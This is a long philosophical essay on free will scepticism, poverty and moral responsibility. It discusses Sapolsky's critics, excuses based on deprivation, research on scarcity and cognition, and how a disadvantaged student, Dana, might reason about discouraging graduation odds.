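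The most detailed criticism comes from the compatibilist John Martin Fischer, who reviewed *Determined* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Sapolsky says that a brain would have free will only if it could produce behaviour free of its own history. Fischer objects that this rules out compatibilism by definition, and he finds no argument against it in the book. He also thinks the graduation example misses the point. If determinism is true, swapping everything that shaped the two people would swap their places, but we would still have to ask whether each acted freely in the life they actually had.

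Sapolsky supports his view with history. People once blamed epileptics for their seizures and mothers for their children's schizophrenia, but stopped when scientists learned more about the causes. He thinks we should eventually stop blaming anyone for anything. Fischer calls this a hasty generalisation. Epilepsy excuses a person because a seizure takes away her control over her movements, not because the seizure has a cause. A carefully planned fraud also has causes in the brain, but those causes include the planning itself.

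Jessica Riskin made a related complaint in *The New York Review of Books*, writing that free will is a philosophical question that science alone can't settle. In *The Atlantic*, Kieran Setiya criticised Sapolsky for neglecting the philosophical literature but praised his account of the science of decisions. These criticisms mean that Sapolsky gives readers who aren't already incompatibilists little reason to accept his conclusion, however much he proves about the brain. They don't refute scepticism itself, because Strawson and Pereboom offer the kind of argument that Fischer finds missing.

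Strawson's argument doesn't depend on Sapolsky's evidence or any other social data. It would be just as strong in a country with a rank slope of zero, because people there would still start life with genes and early experiences they didn't choose. Anyone who accepts it can reach a version of step 5 of the argument from family background (that people don't freely choose whether to improve their lives) without steps 1 and 2.

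The data show how unequal people's starting points are and which inequalities a government might reduce. The almost fivefold gap between rich and poor American children's chances of reaching the top fifth can make free will scepticism seem more convincing, but it can also mislead people about what the view implies. If childhood adversity is what excuses a violent man, a violent man with a happy childhood has less of an excuse. But sceptics think neither man deserves blame in the basic sense.

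### What sceptics keep

Sceptics can accept that people make decisions and that decisions matter. Pereboom thinks that a person can deliberate rationally even if she believes that earlier causes guarantee what she will do. She only needs to be uncertain which option she will take and to believe that, if she judges one option to be best, she will normally act on that judgement.

Van Inwagen's example of a man in a room with two doors shows why Pereboom adds the second condition. The man knows that one door is locked but not which one. He isn't certain which door he will leave by, but he can't sensibly deliberate about it, because his decision might have no effect. Dana also doesn't know whether she will apply to college, but she has good reason to think that she will if she decides to.

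Free will scepticism is also compatible with effort and self-improvement. Strawson says that people can change themselves in some respects, though he thinks North Americans tend to exaggerate how much and Europeans perhaps underestimate it. Sapolsky calls it "ridiculous" to conclude that nothing can change, but he denies that people choose to change, and Fischer takes him to mean that we never make genuine decisions. Scepticism about desert doesn't require that claim. If Dana decides to study harder and her grades improve, a sceptic can say that her decision helped cause the improvement but that she doesn't deserve praise for it in the basic sense.

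Free will sceptics can still give moral advice in a weaker form. Pereboom thinks that if a violent husband could not have acted differently, it would be unfair to tell him that he ought not to have hit his wife, if "ought" is meant as a demand. But we can still say that such violence is bad and recommend that he stop, especially if saying so might help him change.

Sceptics give up the idea that anyone deserves praise, blame, reward or punishment just for what they have done. Sapolsky still wants competent people to become surgeons, but he doesn't think they have earned more consideration than anyone else. He finds this hard to live by and admits he is a hypocrite 99% of the time. Strawson says in an interview, *The Buck Stops -- Where?*, that ultimate responsibility can be proved impossible with complete certainty, but that he can't really accept this himself. He describes someone going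 to buy a cake with her last ten-pound note who passes a charity collector outside the shop. Even if she accepts the basic argument, it will seem to her that what she does next is entirely up to her.

Criminal justice would have to change more. Pereboom and Caruso compare dangerous offenders to people with a serious infectious disease, whom we may isolate to protect others even if they are not to blame for being ill. On this view, the state should treat offenders as well as safety allows and release them when they are no longer dangerous. Fischer objects that we would then have no reason to keep detaining a mass murderer who had sincerely reformed, however soon that happened.

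He applies this to Anders Breivik, who killed 69 people, most of them teenagers, at a Norwegian summer camp in 2011. A court gave Breivik 21 years, the longest sentence available, and Sapolsky approves of the humane conditions of his imprisonment. Fischer asks why a sceptic would want to hold him for 21 years if he stopped being dangerous sooner. Most people share Fischer's discomfort with an early release, but not everyone wants Breivik to stay in prison as deserved punishment. One survivor of the attack said that he should go free after 21 years if he is no longer dangerous.

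## When poverty reduces freedom or responsibility

Free will sceptics think neither a poor thief nor a rich thief deserves blame. Most people think both can deserve blame, but that the poor thief sometimes deserves less. Compatibilists and libertarians can accept the majority view if control over a choice comes in degrees.

Poverty could reduce a person's control by removing options, for example when no bank will lend a family the money for a course. It could also leave an option open but make taking it harder or more of a sacrifice, as when a mother can take a job only if she leaves her toddler with someone she doesn't trust. Or it could impair a person's ability to see what they have reason to do, or to act on it.

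### Fewer options

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argued that we should judge people's freedom by their capabilities, the ways of living they could achieve if they chose to. A wealthy woman on a religious fast may eat as little as a starving woman, but only the wealthy woman could choose to eat. Income is an imperfect guide to capability because a man who uses a wheelchair may need much more money than his neighbour to get to the same job.

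The number of options a person has is also a poor guide to how free they are. Twenty new breakfast cereals would hardly make Dana freer, but she would lose a lot of freedom if the only college she could afford closed. Sen thought we have to consider how valuable people's options are, so freedom has no simple numerical scale.

A person with few options can still choose freely among them. We shouldn't blame her for failing to do what she couldn't do, but having few options doesn't by itself excuse what she did. Nearly everyone has the option of not committing a crime, including a poor man who robbed a shop. If he is less to blame than a rich robber, it must be because he would have faced greater hardship if he hadn't robbed the shop, or because something had damaged his self-control or his understanding.

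### Harder choices

In *Development as Freedom* (1999), Sen recalls a Muslim labourer called Kader Mia, who staggered into the Sen family's garden in Dhaka during the riots of the 1940s with a fatal knife wound in his back. His wife had asked him not to go into a hostile part of the city, but the family had nothing to eat and he had gone to look for work. Kader Mia knew the danger and could have stayed at home, but because he was poor, staying at home would have meant leaving his family hungry.

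Pressure from people's circumstances can affect how much we blame them for doing wrong. In *Fairness and the Architecture of Responsibility*, Brink and Nelkin (2013) argue that blame is fair only if a person had a fair opportunity to avoid wrongdoing. The person must be able to recognise moral reasons and act on them, and their situation must give them a reasonable chance to do so. Suppose a gang threatens to hurt a woman's daughter unless the woman drives the getaway car in a robbery. She knows that robbery is wrong and could refuse, but the threat may excuse her. Under the Model Penal Code, an influential template for American criminal law, this depends partly on whether a person of "reasonable firmness" could have resisted.

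The law of duress mainly covers threats from other people. Brink and Nelkin think natural dangers can excuse in a similar way, and they cite Aristotle's example of a captain who throws valuable cargo overboard in a storm. If they are right, hunger can presumably excuse some acts too. In an extreme case, a theft driven by hunger may not need an excuse. A father who steals bread to keep his child alive has arguably done nothing wrong, because the harm he prevents is much worse than the theft.

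Nelkin (2016) extends this approach in *Difficulty and Degrees of Moral Praiseworthiness and Blameworthiness*. Doing the right thing can be difficult because it requires a large sacrifice or a great deal of effort. Suppose a woman who owes $200 in rent and faces eviction finds a wallet containing $200. If she returns it, she could lose her home. A gambling addict who finds the wallet outside a casino has less to lose by returning it, but he may struggle not to go in and gamble the money. Keeping the money would be wrong in either case, but less blameworthy than if a financially comfortable person with no such struggle kept it. The woman and the addict would also deserve more credit for returning it.

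However, some difficulties don't excuse anyone. A rich miser might also find it agonising to give up $200, but only because he is greedy. The woman's difficulty comes from her situation, so it is a much better excuse. It is harder to decide whether to excuse a person whose bad values came from his upbringing.

### Upbringing and moral understanding

Susan Wolf gives the example of JoJo, the favourite son of a sadistic dictator. JoJo grows up at his father's side and comes to admire him. As an adult, he sends people to prison or the torture chamber on a whim. Nobody forces him to, and he fully approves of his own desires. Wolf (1987) argues in *Sanity and the Metaphysics of Responsibility* that he is still not responsible, because his upbringing has left him unable to see that what he does is wrong. On her view, responsible people need only be sane, meaning that they can understand the world,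 including right and wrong, well enough to correct themselves. They needn't have created themselves, which Galen Strawson rightly says is impossible.

Wolf expected readers to share her judgement of JoJo. Faraci and Shoemaker tested this in *Insanity, Deep Selves, and Moral Responsibility*, and the people they surveyed did not seem to agree with her. It is also unclear whether JoJo lacks an ability or only knowledge, since his mind may work normally and he may just never have met anyone who questioned his father's cruelty. Husak (2025) argues in *Is Fair Opportunity a Comprehensive Theory of Responsibility?* that David Brink's version of the fair-opportunity theory can't explain why ignorance of wrongdoing matters to blame.

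Gary Watson's *Responsibility and the Limits of Evil* (1987) discusses Robert Harris, who murdered two teenage boys in California in 1978 because he wanted their car for a bank robbery, and then ate what was left of their hamburgers. Many readers feel nothing but horror until they learn about his childhood. His father beat him with a bamboo cane and loaded a gun while telling him to run. He had a learning disability and a speech problem, but his family had no money for treatment. His mother left him when he was 14, and he spent most of his early teens in youth facilities and prisons.

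Watson thought that this history makes us ambivalent. We see Harris as a victim as well as a murderer, and we may wonder whether we would have turned out like him. But our sympathy doesn't show that he was unable to act differently. Watson was examining the theory of P. F. Strawson, Galen's father, who connected responsibility with our resentment of people from whom we expect goodwill. If blaming someone means making a moral demand of them, it seems to require that the person could understand it. The philosopher Robert Wallace explains that Watson drew from this the disturbing consequence that extreme evil would exempt a person from responsibility.

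One way to avoid this is to distinguish between people who can't understand moral reasons and people who understand them but don't care. Harris's childhood makes it more plausible that he couldn't understand them, but doesn't prove it.

Neither case shows much about poverty. JoJo must be one of the richest boys in his country. Harris's family was poor, but the violence and abandonment seem more likely to have damaged him than the lack of money. Most poor parents teach their children not to hurt people.

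### Whether money worries impair thinking

Psychologists have tested a more direct way poverty could reduce control. In *Poverty Impedes Cognitive Function*, Mani, Mullainathan and colleagues (2013) proposed that worrying about money uses up attention that people need for other tasks. They asked shoppers at a New Jersey mall to imagine a financial problem, such as a car repair that cost either $150 or $1,500, with the amount chosen at random. The shoppers then took a reasoning test, in which they completed patterns of shapes, and a test of how well they could override their first impulse.

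Shoppers with lower and higher incomes did about equally well when the repair was cheap. When it was expensive, the lower-income half did much worse, while the higher-income half did about the same as before. The effects were around 0.9 standard deviations, or about 13 points on an IQ scale. The pattern also appeared when the researchers paid people for correct answers, but not when the problems used the same numbers and had nothing to do with money.

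Mani and colleagues also tested 464 sugarcane farmers in southern India, who get most of their income once a year. Before the harvest, 78% had recently pawned belongings, compared with 4% afterwards. They solved an average of 4.35 reasoning problems out of 10 before the harvest and 5.45 after it. Because sugar mills stagger the harvest, the researchers could account for the time of year. The results were similar for farmers who had finished harvesting but had not yet received their money, so hard physical work doesn't seem to explain the difference.

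Jelte Wicherts and Annemarie Zand Scholten soon challenged the mall experiments. They argued that the results disappeared when they used people's actual incomes instead of dividing everyone into rich and poor, and that some of the tests were too easy. Mani and colleagues replied that the effect remained when they combined the experiments. Leandro Carvalho and two colleagues then randomly assigned low-income Americans to be tested shortly before or after payday, and found no difference in cognitive performance. But the shortage of money a few days before payday may be much milder than in the weeks before a harvest.

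Later experiments on scarcity have also had mixed results. *Empirical audit and review and an assessment of evidentiary value* repeated 20 studies of scarcity's psychological effects and reported "some strong successes and other undeniable failures".

The largest recent test found no sign that reminders of money affect the attention of poorer and richer people differently. *Do scarcity-related cues affect the sustained attentional performance of the poor* (Szecsi, Bognar and Szaszi, 2025) reports an experiment with 4,280 people in Hungary. Some saw phrases such as "unpaid bills" or "original Rolex" and others saw neutral phrases, then everyone took an attention test. The money phrases made people think about scarcity but not worry about their finances, so the experiment did not test the effect of worry itself.

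An earlier review of 13 studies by Szecsi and Szaszi found an average effect of 0.07 standard deviations, with a margin of error that included zero. The estimated spread of true effects was much larger, about 0.37 standard deviations, so the effect could be substantial in some settings and reversed in others. The typical experiment had only about 96 participants, too few to reliably detect anything but a very large effect.

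*Scarcity, cognition, and health decision-making* (Zhu, You and colleagues, October 2026) shows the same inconsistency. The researchers asked 479 adults in two poor regions of rural China how they would cope with unexpected bills of either 1,000 or 20,000 yuan, along with other money problems. The harder problems made people in both regions more worried. In Yunnan, average scores on a reasoning test were 61.5% after the easier problems and 54.6% after the harder ones. In Shaanxi, where incomes were less than half those in Yunnan, there was no meaningful difference. People there may have been so used to hardship that another imaginary bill had no effect, or their scores may already have been too low for worry to reduce them further.

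Long-term poverty is more consistently associated with lower scores on cognitive tests. *Financial scarcity and cognitive performance*, a meta-analysis of 29 datasets by Almeida, Scott and colleagues (2024), found a difference of 0.29 to 0.58 standard deviations, according to the review *The Impact of Financial Resources on Cognitive Performance* by Szecsi, Kolumban and colleagues (2025). The meta-analysis found larger differences where poverty was more severe. But much of this evidence is correlational, and Zhu and colleagues note that the difference shrinks sharply after accounting for education.

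Money worries therefore probably impair some people's thinking in some situations, but researchers can't yet reliably say whose or when. The evidence from the Indian farmers deserves more weight than the evidence from experiments with phrases or imaginary bills, because the farmers were actually short of money.

Poor people can also get worse results because of their situation, not because they think less well. In an influential 2012 study, players of a video game shot at blueberries. "Poor" players had 3 shots per round and "rich" players had 15, and some players in each group could borrow shots from later rounds at 100% interest. The poor players borrowed 24% of their budget and the rich players 2%. The researchers concluded that scarcity had made the poor players neglect the cost of borrowing. Pesch, Langenhoff and Srinivasan (2026) reanalysed the data in *Revisiting evidence for an attentional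 tunneling effect caused by scarcity*. They found that poor players ran out of shots, and so had to decide whether to borrow, in 45% of rounds, compared with 2% for rich players. When faced with that decision, poor players turned down the loan 31% of the time, while rich players never did.

Even the largest estimates would excuse very little serious wrongdoing. Mani and colleagues compare the effect of money worries to losing a night's sleep. Lost sleep is a fair excuse for misreading a loan contract, but not for robbing a shop, because it takes little mental effort to see that robbery is wrong. Brink and Nelkin similarly suggest that people may need less mental capacity to be responsible for a clear wrong, such as an unprovoked assault, than for a mistake in a confusing or stressful situation. Money worries are a more plausible excuse for a student who gives up on a complicated financial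 aid form than for a violent offender.

### A defence for severe deprivation

*United States v. Alexander*, an American case from the early 1970s, concerned Benjamin Murdock, a young Black man who had shot two Marines dead in a Washington restaurant after one of their group used a racial insult. A psychiatrist testified that Murdock had an abnormal mental condition rooted in his deprived childhood and had been unable to control his reaction. His lawyer argued that this resulted from a "rotten social background". The trial judge told the jury that Murdock's social background was not the issue, and the appeals court upheld his conviction.

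David Bazelon, the appeals court's chief judge, disagreed about Murdock. He thought the jury should have been free to consider whether Murdock's background had impaired his control so badly that it would be unjust to hold him responsible. But he recognised that it would be hard to know what to do with a defendant who was acquitted for this reason and was still dangerous, since hospital treatment can't undo a deprived childhood.

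In his 1985 article "Rotten Social Background", the law professor Richard Delgado asked whether severe deprivation should be a criminal defence in its own right. He considered several forms of the defence, including one for people whose surroundings had left them prone to uncontrollable rage and one for people so isolated from the rest of society that they had never absorbed its values.

Stephen Morse, a law professor and psychologist, had already argued against Bazelon in 1976. He accepted that poverty can make it harder to obey the law, but thought that it seldom makes it too hard. He later called the belief that a cause is automatically an excuse the "fundamental psycholegal error". If every cause were an excuse, and all behaviour has causes, nobody would be responsible for anything. A deprived childhood can help explain a crime, but it excuses the offender only if it left him with too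 little understanding or control, or with an unfairly hard choice.

Brink and Nelkin agree with Morse that a cause, even an abnormal one, doesn't excuse anyone by itself. But a background that partly impairs someone's control may still reduce his responsibility, and they criticise American law for largely ignoring partial excuses when a jury decides on guilt. One exception is provocation, which can reduce murder to manslaughter. Otherwise, judges usually consider partial excuses at sentencing, when they may give them little weight or have to impose a fixed minimum sentence. Brink and Nelkin would add a third verdict, guilty but only partially responsible. Morse once opposed partial excuses, but by 2003 he supported such a verdict.

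This seems better than a separate defence for deprivation. It would let a jury consider a terrible childhood to the extent that it had damaged the defendant's abilities. It would also cover a rich man if childhood abuse had done him the same damage.

### Poor people who obey the law

Critics say that any excuse based on deprivation insults the many poor people who obey the law. Such an excuse seems to imply that poor people can't control themselves, or that they deserve less respect than people held fully responsible. If courts treated poverty as a sign of weak self-control, employers and police might do the same, and officials might feel entitled to make poor people's decisions for them. Many crime victims are also poor and may not want courts to excuse the people who harmed them.

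The objection is a good one against excusing people because of their income, but much weaker against excusing an individual because of an impairment or an unusually hard choice. Most teenagers don't commit robberies, but it doesn't insult them to treat a 14-year-old robber more leniently because he was less able than an adult to resist his friends. Likewise, most poor people obey the law, which shows that poverty rarely makes crime unavoidable, but not that every poor defendant had the same opportunity to obey it. Under Nelkin's approach, law-abiding people also get more credit for doing right when it is difficult.

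If a defendant says he faced an unfairly hard choice, a court would need to know why he wanted the money, what legal ways he had of getting it, and what he would have suffered without it. If he says his control was poor, the court could look at medical and school records, clinical tests, and how he behaved when he had a strong reason to restrain himself. A man who waits for a police officer to leave before attacking someone has at least some control. Brink and Nelkin think it can be hard, but not impossible, to tell whether a person couldn't control himself or just didn't. They mention physical tests of how strongly people respond to others' distress.

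A low income doesn't show that a person has a serious impairment, just as a neighbourhood's crime rate doesn't show that one resident is guilty. Even if serious impairments are more common among poor people, most poor people probably don't have one. If so, courts that excused people for being poor would be wrong in most cases, and they would overlook everyone with an impairment who isn't poor.

The same is true outside the courts. Dana's parents are at the 20th income percentile, but we can't tell from that whether money worries have clouded her judgement about college. We would learn more by asking whether she knows what college would cost, how she reached her decision, and whether she still thinks the same in a week when her family has paid the rent.

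## What to believe about one's own chances

Unlike the courts and researchers who assess her, Dana has to judge her own chances before she acts. Suppose she reads that only 15% of students with her family background get a degree. She may conclude that she will probably fail, and wonder whether she can sincerely resolve to succeed.

### Choosing a comparison group

The 15% covers everyone with Dana's background, including people who never applied. In the earlier invented example, 30 of every 100 poor students applied and 15 of them finished, so the rate among applicants was 50%. Dana decides for herself whether to apply, so when she asks what would happen if she did, she should leave out the 70 who didn't.

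But 50% may be wrong for her too, because students who apply differ from students who don't. Suppose 30 of the 100 are well prepared for college and 70 are not.

| Group | Students | Number who apply | Chance of finishing after applying | Number who finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well prepared | 30 | 20 | 60% | 12 |
| Less well prepared | 70 | 10 | 30% | 3 |
| Everyone | 100 | 30 | 50% | 15 |

If Dana is less well prepared, applying raises her chance of a degree from zero to 30%. The 50% rate among applicants is higher only because most of them are well prepared, and applying would not make her better prepared. If all 70 students who didn't apply had done so, about 34% of them would have finished.

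She could narrow the group further. Perhaps eight students from her school with similar grades and incomes went to the college she has in mind, and two of them finished. That is 25%, but with only eight people the typical error is about 15 percentage points, so the true chance could easily be 10% or 40%. There is no formula for how far to narrow the group, but she wants one that resembles her in ways that affect finishing and is large enough to give a steady figure. Even the best forecasts of individual lives have been poor, so any figure will be rough.

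A student with enough to gain from a degree could reasonably apply even if she believes that her chance of success is below 50%.

### Resolving to do something difficult

It is odd to say "I'm going to graduate, but I probably won't." The philosopher Berislav Marušić discusses this kind of problem in *Belief and Difficult Action* and in his book *Evidence and Agency* (2015). He holds that a resolution is insincere if the person doesn't believe she will carry it out. Evidentialists hold that we should believe only what our evidence supports. If both views are right, people who resolve to quit smoking, knowing how often smokers fail, are either insincere or irrational.

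One option is to resolve only to try. *Promising to Try* (2015) discusses this option for promises, along with a dilemma that Marušić raises for it. If a smoker's promise to try to quit commits her to resisting every temptation, she still has good evidence that she will break it. Otherwise, the promise commits her to hardly anything.

Marušić himself thinks we can sometimes rationally believe we will do something even when the odds are against it. If an action is up to us, we may settle whether we will do it by considering our reasons for doing it, and we shouldn't treat other people's failures as grounds for predicting our own. A bookmaker taking bets on us should use the failure rate, because the decision isn't his. In the 3:AM interview *Evidence, Agency and Bad Faith*, Marušić says that something difficult can be up to us, but something impossible can't. He also thinks that evidence of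 difficulty can be a good reason not to take on a goal, or to prepare for it more carefully.

Marušić counts an action as up to us if we will succeed as long as we keep trying. Morton and Paul (2019) point out in *Grit* that people who start a long and difficult project seldom know whether continued effort will be enough. Dana knows that she can complete the application form, but not that she can complete a degree, because she might work hard for four years and still run out of money or fail a required course. Marušić's view therefore gives much stronger support to the belief that she will apply than to the belief that she will graduate.

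Marušić's view also has trouble with people who need safeguards against their own habits. A student who has missed seven of her last ten deadlines could ask a friend to check on her every evening, but that would be a nuisance for both of them. Marušić can say that the friend makes the work easier, which is a reason to ask. But to decide whether the nuisance is worth it, the student has to predict how likely she is to miss the deadline without the friend's help. Marušić accepts that planning such safeguards can require us to look at ourselves as an observer would. This weakens his case for setting aside one's past record, since the people who most need safeguards are those with the worst records.

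Evidentialists have a simpler reply. *The Promising Puzzle* argues that promising against the evidence is morally problematic, but that our evidence often supports believing we will do what many others have failed to do. A base rate is only part of a person's evidence. A smoker who has gone six months without a cigarette, for example, has evidence that the average failure rate leaves out. Evidentialism requires Dana to start from the 15% only if she knows nothing more specific about herself, and she knows a good deal. The reply won't help someone whose fuller evidence is just as discouraging.

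Morton and Paul reject the other half of the puzzle. They think a person can sincerely commit herself to a goal as long as she believes success is possible. Their example is a student who turns down a well-paid job and moves across the country to start a PhD. Many students leave her programme without finishing, and she isn't sure she will finish, but nobody would say she lacks commitment.

This seems right, and it suggests how Dana could avoid the dilemma about trying. She can resolve to attend every class, see a tutor after her first bad mark and retake any course she fails. That is a substantial commitment, and she may have good evidence that she will keep it. She can do this while thinking that her chance of a degree is 30%.

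### How much bad news should change her mind

Someone who starts out with a 30% chance also has to know when to stop. Morton and Paul argue that people often abandon a goal they want as much as ever because a setback has made them less confident of reaching it. A person with grit keeps going partly because she needs stronger evidence before she loses that confidence.

Someone who quit whenever a setback made an alternative look better would rarely finish anything that took years. Suppose a PhD student values finishing at 100 points, a career in law at 60, and failing at either at zero. She has a 90% chance of succeeding in law, so law is worth 54 points on average. If she thinks she has a 60% chance of finishing the PhD, it is worth 60 points and she should stay. If a journal then rejects her first article and her estimate falls to 50%, the PhD is worth 50 points and law looks better. An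 encouraging letter from another journal the next month might have brought her estimate back to 60%, but by then she would have left.

Morton and Paul propose that committing to a goal can reasonably raise a person's evidential threshold, meaning how strong new evidence must be before she changes her belief about her chances. A first-year student who hasn't chosen a subject may rule out English after one terrible grade. Once she has committed to physics, one terrible exam should no longer be enough to make her rule it out. She should still use the exam to see what to work on, and remember it in case more bad results follow. If they keep coming, at some point she should sharply lower her estimate of her chances.

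The theory depends on Morton and Paul's disputed claim that the same evidence can permit more than one reasonable conclusion, especially about distant goals. They think practical needs can then help decide which standard of evidence a person should use. Some philosophers believe that a body of evidence always supports exactly one attitude, and they would say that the committed student is just slow to accept bad news.

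*Hope as a Source of Grit* (2021) offers a rival account based on hope, which might let a person persevere without raising her estimate of success. Morton and Paul had already considered this kind of view, and they think hope makes most sense when someone has no good alternative, as in a serious illness. They compare a novelist who plans her life around becoming famous, while believing she almost certainly won't, to someone who treats a ladder as safe while believing it isn't.

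Dana can't use their theory to dismiss the 15%, because the higher threshold applies only to evidence that arrives after she commits herself, and she already has the base rate. They give the example of an adult who has tried many times to run a mile in under ten minutes, never managed it, and now resolves to become a world-class runner. The resolution doesn't weaken the evidence from those earlier attempts.

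Morton and Paul also doubt that grit is equally useful to everyone. A student from a poor family who refuses to drop a course and then fails it could lose his funding and have to leave college, while a richer student's parents might pay for another attempt. They suggest that people in severe poverty may do better to stay alert to signs of failure even after committing themselves. But poor students may also encounter misleading signs of failure more often. A student who sees hardly anyone like herself among the successful may wrongly take this as evidence about her own ability. So Dana needs to know what she would lose by failing a course, and the last date she could drop it without losing her grant.

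### Acting to defeat a prediction

People sometimes set out to prove a discouraging forecast wrong. In 1965 the philosopher Michael Scriven argued that this makes human behaviour inherently unpredictable. The British brain scientist Donald MacKay made the related point that a prediction might be correct as long as you never hear it, but believing it would change your brain, and so might change what you do.

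Defeating a prediction doesn't take a human being. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a box with a red light and a green light. If someone feeds it the prediction that it will flash green, it flashes red, and if the prediction is red, it flashes green. The predictor needs an announcement that matches the result:

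- Announce green, and the box flashes red.
- Announce red, and the box flashes green.

No announced prediction will be correct, however much the predictor knows and however fast it calculates. Yet any programmer could build the box, and everything it does has a sufficient cause. An outsider who kept quiet could predict the whole episode, including the predictor's wrong announcement and the colour that followed. So Dana's defying a forecast doesn't show that her choice was undetermined.

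A predictor inside a deterministic world can't use its knowledge of the past to get the answer right. Ismael's explanation is that only complete knowledge of the past would be enough, and someone inside the universe can collect facts forever without being able to establish that none are missing.

Philosophers disagree about what this means for free will. Ismael (2016), in *The Paradox of Predictability*, argues that making it your policy to defy predictions is a kind of freedom that can exist in a deterministic world. Syrakos (2024), in *Free will and the paradox of predictability*, denies that the puzzle supports compatibilism. The box lends his view some support, since it can defy predictions as reliably as a person can and nobody thinks it has free will. Takács goes further than Scriven and holds that the paradox shows determinism to be self-contradictory. This is hard to accept, because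 a deterministic box can produce the paradox without any contradiction, even though no prediction announced to a working box can be correct.

The puzzle also affects fewer forecasts than it might seem to. If Dana is told that she won't apply, she can prove the prediction wrong by applying, but if she is told that she will fail calculus, wanting to pass isn't enough to prove it wrong. Graduating wouldn't refute the 15% estimate either, because that estimate implies that 15 in every 100 students will graduate.

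An announced rate can be correct even when people react against it. Suppose that gloomier forecasts make students work harder, so that announcing a graduation rate of *x* produces an actual rate of 45% − *x*/2. Announcing 15% would produce 37.5%, but announcing 30% would produce 30%. A forecaster who understood how students react could therefore publish an accurate rate, although she still couldn't announce a correct yes-or-no prediction to a student determined to defy it.

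### What people do when they hear their odds

Many people may lose confidence when they learn of discouraging odds. Some of the best evidence concerns polygenic scores, which add up the tiny effects of thousands of genetic variants to predict an outcome such as years of schooling. *The geneticization of education and its bioethical implications* notes that parents and children can already buy genetic reports on educational attainment for less than $10.

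Matthews, Lebowitz and colleagues (2021), in *Pygmalion in the genes*, recruited 477 Americans aged 18 to 25 online. They asked one group to imagine that a DNA test had given them a low score for education, and another group to imagine a high one. A third group read nothing about genes. The low-score group rated their academic ability 0.62 standard deviations lower than the third group did, which puts the average member of the low-score group below about 73% of the third group. They also rated their general competence 0.59 standard deviations lower and their self-esteem 0.35 lower. Imagining a high score had no significant benefit. In a second experiment, people thought a classmate called Jane had less educational potential if they read that her score was low.

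Matthews, Zhang and Martschenko (2024), in *Schoolhouse risk*, found similar effects in two further studies of 1,188 students each, although only the measures of competence and academic ability differed significantly in the second. They also tried adding information that might reduce these effects, but their studies were too small to show whether it helped.

Nobody in these experiments received a real score. The 2021 study didn't measure grades. It asked people how they would answer if they had a score, and some may have described how they thought a discouraged person would feel. Experiments in which people believe the result are more convincing. In *Effects of bogus genetic feedback on subjective and physiological responses*, people who received a false report that their genes made them prone to stress felt more restless right afterwards than people who were told the opposite. Matthews and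 colleagues also cite a 2014 study in which older adults who knew they carried a gene linked to Alzheimer's disease did worse on memory tests than carriers who didn't know.

A low score could also harm someone by changing how other people treat them. *Genetic tests as prophecy* warns that if a teacher sees a child's score and expects less of the child, those lower expectations may help make the prediction come true. The score would then look more accurate than it was.

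Psychologists have also tested the effects of a more general message, that nobody has free will. In 2008 Kathleen Vohs and Jonathan Schooler had some people read a passage by the biologist Francis Crick arguing that free will is implausible, while others read a passage from the same book on another subject. The first group cheated more on a test. Later experiments linked similar messages to more aggression and less helpfulness, and some researchers warned against spreading the idea. But several attempts to repeat the main findings failed, including a 2017 study by Andrew Monroe and colleagues that found no effect on moral behaviour, blame or punishment.

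*Manipulating Belief in Free Will and Its Downstream Consequences* (Genschow, Cracco and colleagues, 2022) combined 145 experiments, 95 of them unpublished. Messages against free will weakened belief in it by only 0.29 standard deviations, and the effect seemed to fade within a single session. The estimated effect on antisocial behaviour was zero after the researchers corrected for differences between small and large studies. The uncorrected estimate was an increase of 0.33 standard deviations, but small studies had produced most of it and larger ones tended to find nothing. The researchers also found no reliable effect on cheating, conformity or punishment.

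These results give sceptics little reason to keep quiet for the public's sake, but they don't prove that belief in free will is unimportant. A few minutes' reading may be too little to change how anyone behaves, and someone who spent years convinced that her choices made no difference might well act differently.

Genschow and colleagues distinguish belief in free will from self-efficacy, which is a person's confidence that she can do a particular thing. The imagined genetic scores lowered something much closer to self-efficacy than to belief in free will. Dana could believe firmly in free will and still be discouraged by hearing that students like her fail.

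The same background can also be presented more encouragingly. *The Strengths of People in Low-SES Positions* (SES means socioeconomic status) reports that students from poorer backgrounds got better results over one semester after an exercise that presented their background as a source of strength. A counsellor who tells Dana about the 15% could also tell her how applicants with her grades have done and why some of them left. If most left because they ran out of money, she would know to compare grants before choosing a college.
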